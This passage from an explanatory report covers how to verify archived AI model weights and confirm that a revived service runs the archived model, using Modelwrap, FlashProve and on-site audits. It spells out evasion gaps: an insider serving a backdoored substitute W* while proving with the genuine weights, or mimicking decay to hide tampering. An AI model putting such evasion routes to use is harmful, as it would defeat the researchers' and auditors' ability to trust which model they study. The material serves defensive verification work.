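However, a recoverable file can still contain an edit. If an insider changes one block and leaves the redundant ones alone, the customer could still reconstruct the original, but anyone who loads the file without doing so gets the edited weights. Detecting a small, deliberate edit therefore requires a full hash, even when codes protect the archive against loss.

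### Checking each block as a server loads it

Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models in trusted execution environments, built Modelwrap, a tool that checks each block of a model's weights when a server reads it. The hardware can attest to the software it started with, but the server loads the weights afterwards, so an ordinary attestation doesn't cover them. Modelwrap builds a Merkle tree over a disk image of the model and puts the root in the startup settings, which the attestation does cover. Then dm-verity, a part of Linux, hashes each block the server requests and follows its path up the tree to the root. If the result doesn't match the root, the server gets an error instead of the block.

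Even a one-bit change to the disk therefore cannot reach the model. Modelwrap also detects changes made after an auditor has hashed the disk.

Tinfoil's measurements suggest that this is practical. The tree adds about 0.8% to the size of the image, since each 4 KB block needs a 32-byte hash. Building the image for Kimi K2, a 554 GB open model, took 13 minutes and 25 seconds. At the same pace, a 2 TB model would take about 48 minutes. Loading a model from a fast disk takes about 80% longer with the checks, but once the weights are in the graphics card's memory, the model runs at full speed.

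A company can keep the weights secret by building the image itself, encrypting the disk and releasing the key only to hardware that has attested that it is running the right software. Users see the root hash in the attestation and can tell whether they are getting the same model as yesterday.

To tell whether a model packaged with Modelwrap is the archived one, verifiers need an anchored root to compare with the model's root. They can't use the manifest's digest for this, because Modelwrap's root covers a whole disk image, including its file system. A witness at the archiving ceremony should therefore compute both the digest and the root from the same files, and the developer should anchor both.

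*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the research organization FAR.AI's summary of a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, reports that proving which version of a model is running appears technically tractable with current methods. It also lists limits of the hardware approach. Outsiders must trust the chip's manufacturer and its handling of the keys. The hardware usually offers limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, which matters here because an insider may be able to open the server. Current implementations are also typically unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory.

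### Proofs that a reply came from committed weights

Cryptography can do this without requiring trust in a chip. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), from Anthropic and several partners, presents FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. The proofs are zero-knowledge, so clients learn nothing about the weights.

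The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports these figures:

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Downloading the commitment | 6.5 MB |
| Proving | about 110 tokens (word pieces) per second on one Nvidia H100 chip |
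| Downloading the proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Checking that proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| Overhead per chip, compared with running the model normally | about 72 times, or 94 times at the heaviest load |

According to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026), the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve's overhead is still far too high to use it for every customer question, but it would hardly matter to a researcher who wants to ask a retired model a hundred questions.

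Anthropic calls the work intermediate progress, and some gaps remain. The team proved the protocol's security in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, but does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system. As Pogorelec notes, someone therefore has to compare them by hand.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper on a competing system, points out further limits of FlashProve. By default, a FlashProve proof covers a single token, the most likely one after the text so far. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and a reply that someone has cut short passes as a shorter reply.

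FlashProve also proves the output of an integer version of the model, made from a compressed release with four bits per weight. The integer version's most likely token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that providers don't run the integer model, so an honest provider will sometimes be unable to produce a proof. A company could avoid this by giving researchers the integer version, but the researchers would then be studying a close approximation of the archived model.

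The two newer systems make different tradeoffs. Sable's proofs cover whole replies, including token sampling, but they are not zero-knowledge. About 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights, so Solberg intends the system for open models. Song's system commits to the weights in the format the provider actually uses but checks only random samples of the computation. With its default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass.

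FlashProve's commitment needs an anchor as much as a digest does, since an insider could compute a commitment to W\* in 39 minutes. But anchoring the commitment doesn't connect it to the archived files. The commitment covers the converted integer weights and includes random values that hide them, so nobody can derive it from the archive's digest. To connect the two, an auditor has to repeat the conversion and the commitment on the archived files, using the company's random values, and sign a statement containing both the digest and the commitment.

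A busy service would have to repeat this process. According to Solberg, one commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of proofs, and the tests used batches of 24 requests. A retired model may never need a second commitment. The proofs are also suited to long-term use because they rely on hash functions and would remain secure even if elliptic-curve cryptography were broken.

### One file in storage, another in use

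Suppose a company keeps the genuine W in its archive and brings model M back into service in 2035, but loads W\* instead. The archive passes a full hash and every proof of retrievability, while researchers talk to the substitute. The four methods differ in what they can detect:

| Check | One altered block in the archive | A different model in service | What outsiders must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
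| Full hash on site | Detected | Missed | The auditor |
| Proof of retrievability | Almost always missed | Missed | The source of the challenges and, if the scheme uses tags, their maker |
| Modelwrap | Detected when a server reads it | Detected if users compare the attested root with the anchored one | The chip's manufacturer |
| FlashProve | Not checked | Detected when the committed model would have answered differently | The checking software and the link between the commitment and the archive |

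FlashProve does not show which file produced a reply. Song notes that the newer system's proofs show possession of a valid computation, not what ran on which chip. A company could likewise answer with W\* and compute the FlashProve proofs with W. This does no harm as long as both models choose the same tokens, and if a backdoor in W\* changes the answer, the company cannot produce a proof for it. Researchers should therefore insist on a proof for every reply and have all its tokens checked. By default, FlashProve checks only one token, which could be correct even if the backdoor changes other parts of the reply.

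If the company offers neither tool, an on-site auditor can partly check that the revived service runs the model on the hashed disks. After hashing the disks, the auditor watches the company load the model from them onto a machine with no other storage. The auditor then sends the same prompts to this machine and the revived service and compares the answers, as at the archiving ceremony. The company can still switch models after the auditor leaves, so the auditor should keep sending the service prompts from ordinary accounts and, at the next visit, compare its answers with those of the model on the disks.

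### When the digests do not match

A mismatch shows that the checker hashed different bytes from those the witness hashed at archiving. The cause may be a mistake in the check, such as the wrong shard size, an extra file or a digest that the company has since openly replaced. The auditor should rule this out by repeating the check on a second machine and testing the same settings on a model known to match.

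If the mismatch remains, the auditor should copy the faulty files before anyone repairs them, because a repair would destroy the evidence. The manifest shows which shards differ, but the auditor has to compare them with an intact copy to find out what changed inside them.

If the weights don't match the anchored digest, authenticated encryption, such as AES-GCM, can help explain why. A file damaged by a failing disk gives an error when decrypted, so if the file decrypts cleanly but has the wrong digest, the disk is unlikely to be the cause. Somebody with the key probably encrypted altered weights, though a memory fault during an earlier re-encryption could have the same effect.

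The size of the changes is another clue. A fault that flips random bits is as likely to hit an important bit as an unimportant one. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format for weights, flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns 0.01 into about 3 × 10³⁶. Further training, by contrast, usually shifts many weights slightly. If ten thousand weights have changed and every one is within 1% of its original value, random bit flips did not cause the changes. Decay also tends to damage neighboring data, so the auditor should check the disk's error log and other files on the same disk.

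An insider can imitate decay by overwriting a shard with noise or flipping a few well-chosen bits, so these clues can provide strong evidence of tampering but cannot rule it out. Whether the file decayed or was tampered with, it has failed the check, and the company should not present it as the original.

If the archive stored redundant blocks, it can use them to repair limited damage. Otherwise it needs another copy. Two damaged copies may be enough if they are damaged in different places. If shards 12 and 700 are bad in one copy and shard 43 is bad in the other, the archive can combine the good shards and check each against the manifest. The archive can take a replacement shard from any source, even a stolen copy, because a matching digest shows that the shard is genuine.

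The second copy should be out of reach of the first copy's administrators, or one insider could overwrite both. A storage company could hold it encrypted. The AI company could then use proofs of retrievability for their original purpose, which is to let a customer check that it can get its file back. The AI company must also keep the decryption key in more than one place, since the copy is useless without it.

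If no intact copy of a shard survives, the original model is lost. Researchers may still be able to run what remains, and they can use the manifest to identify which shards to distrust.
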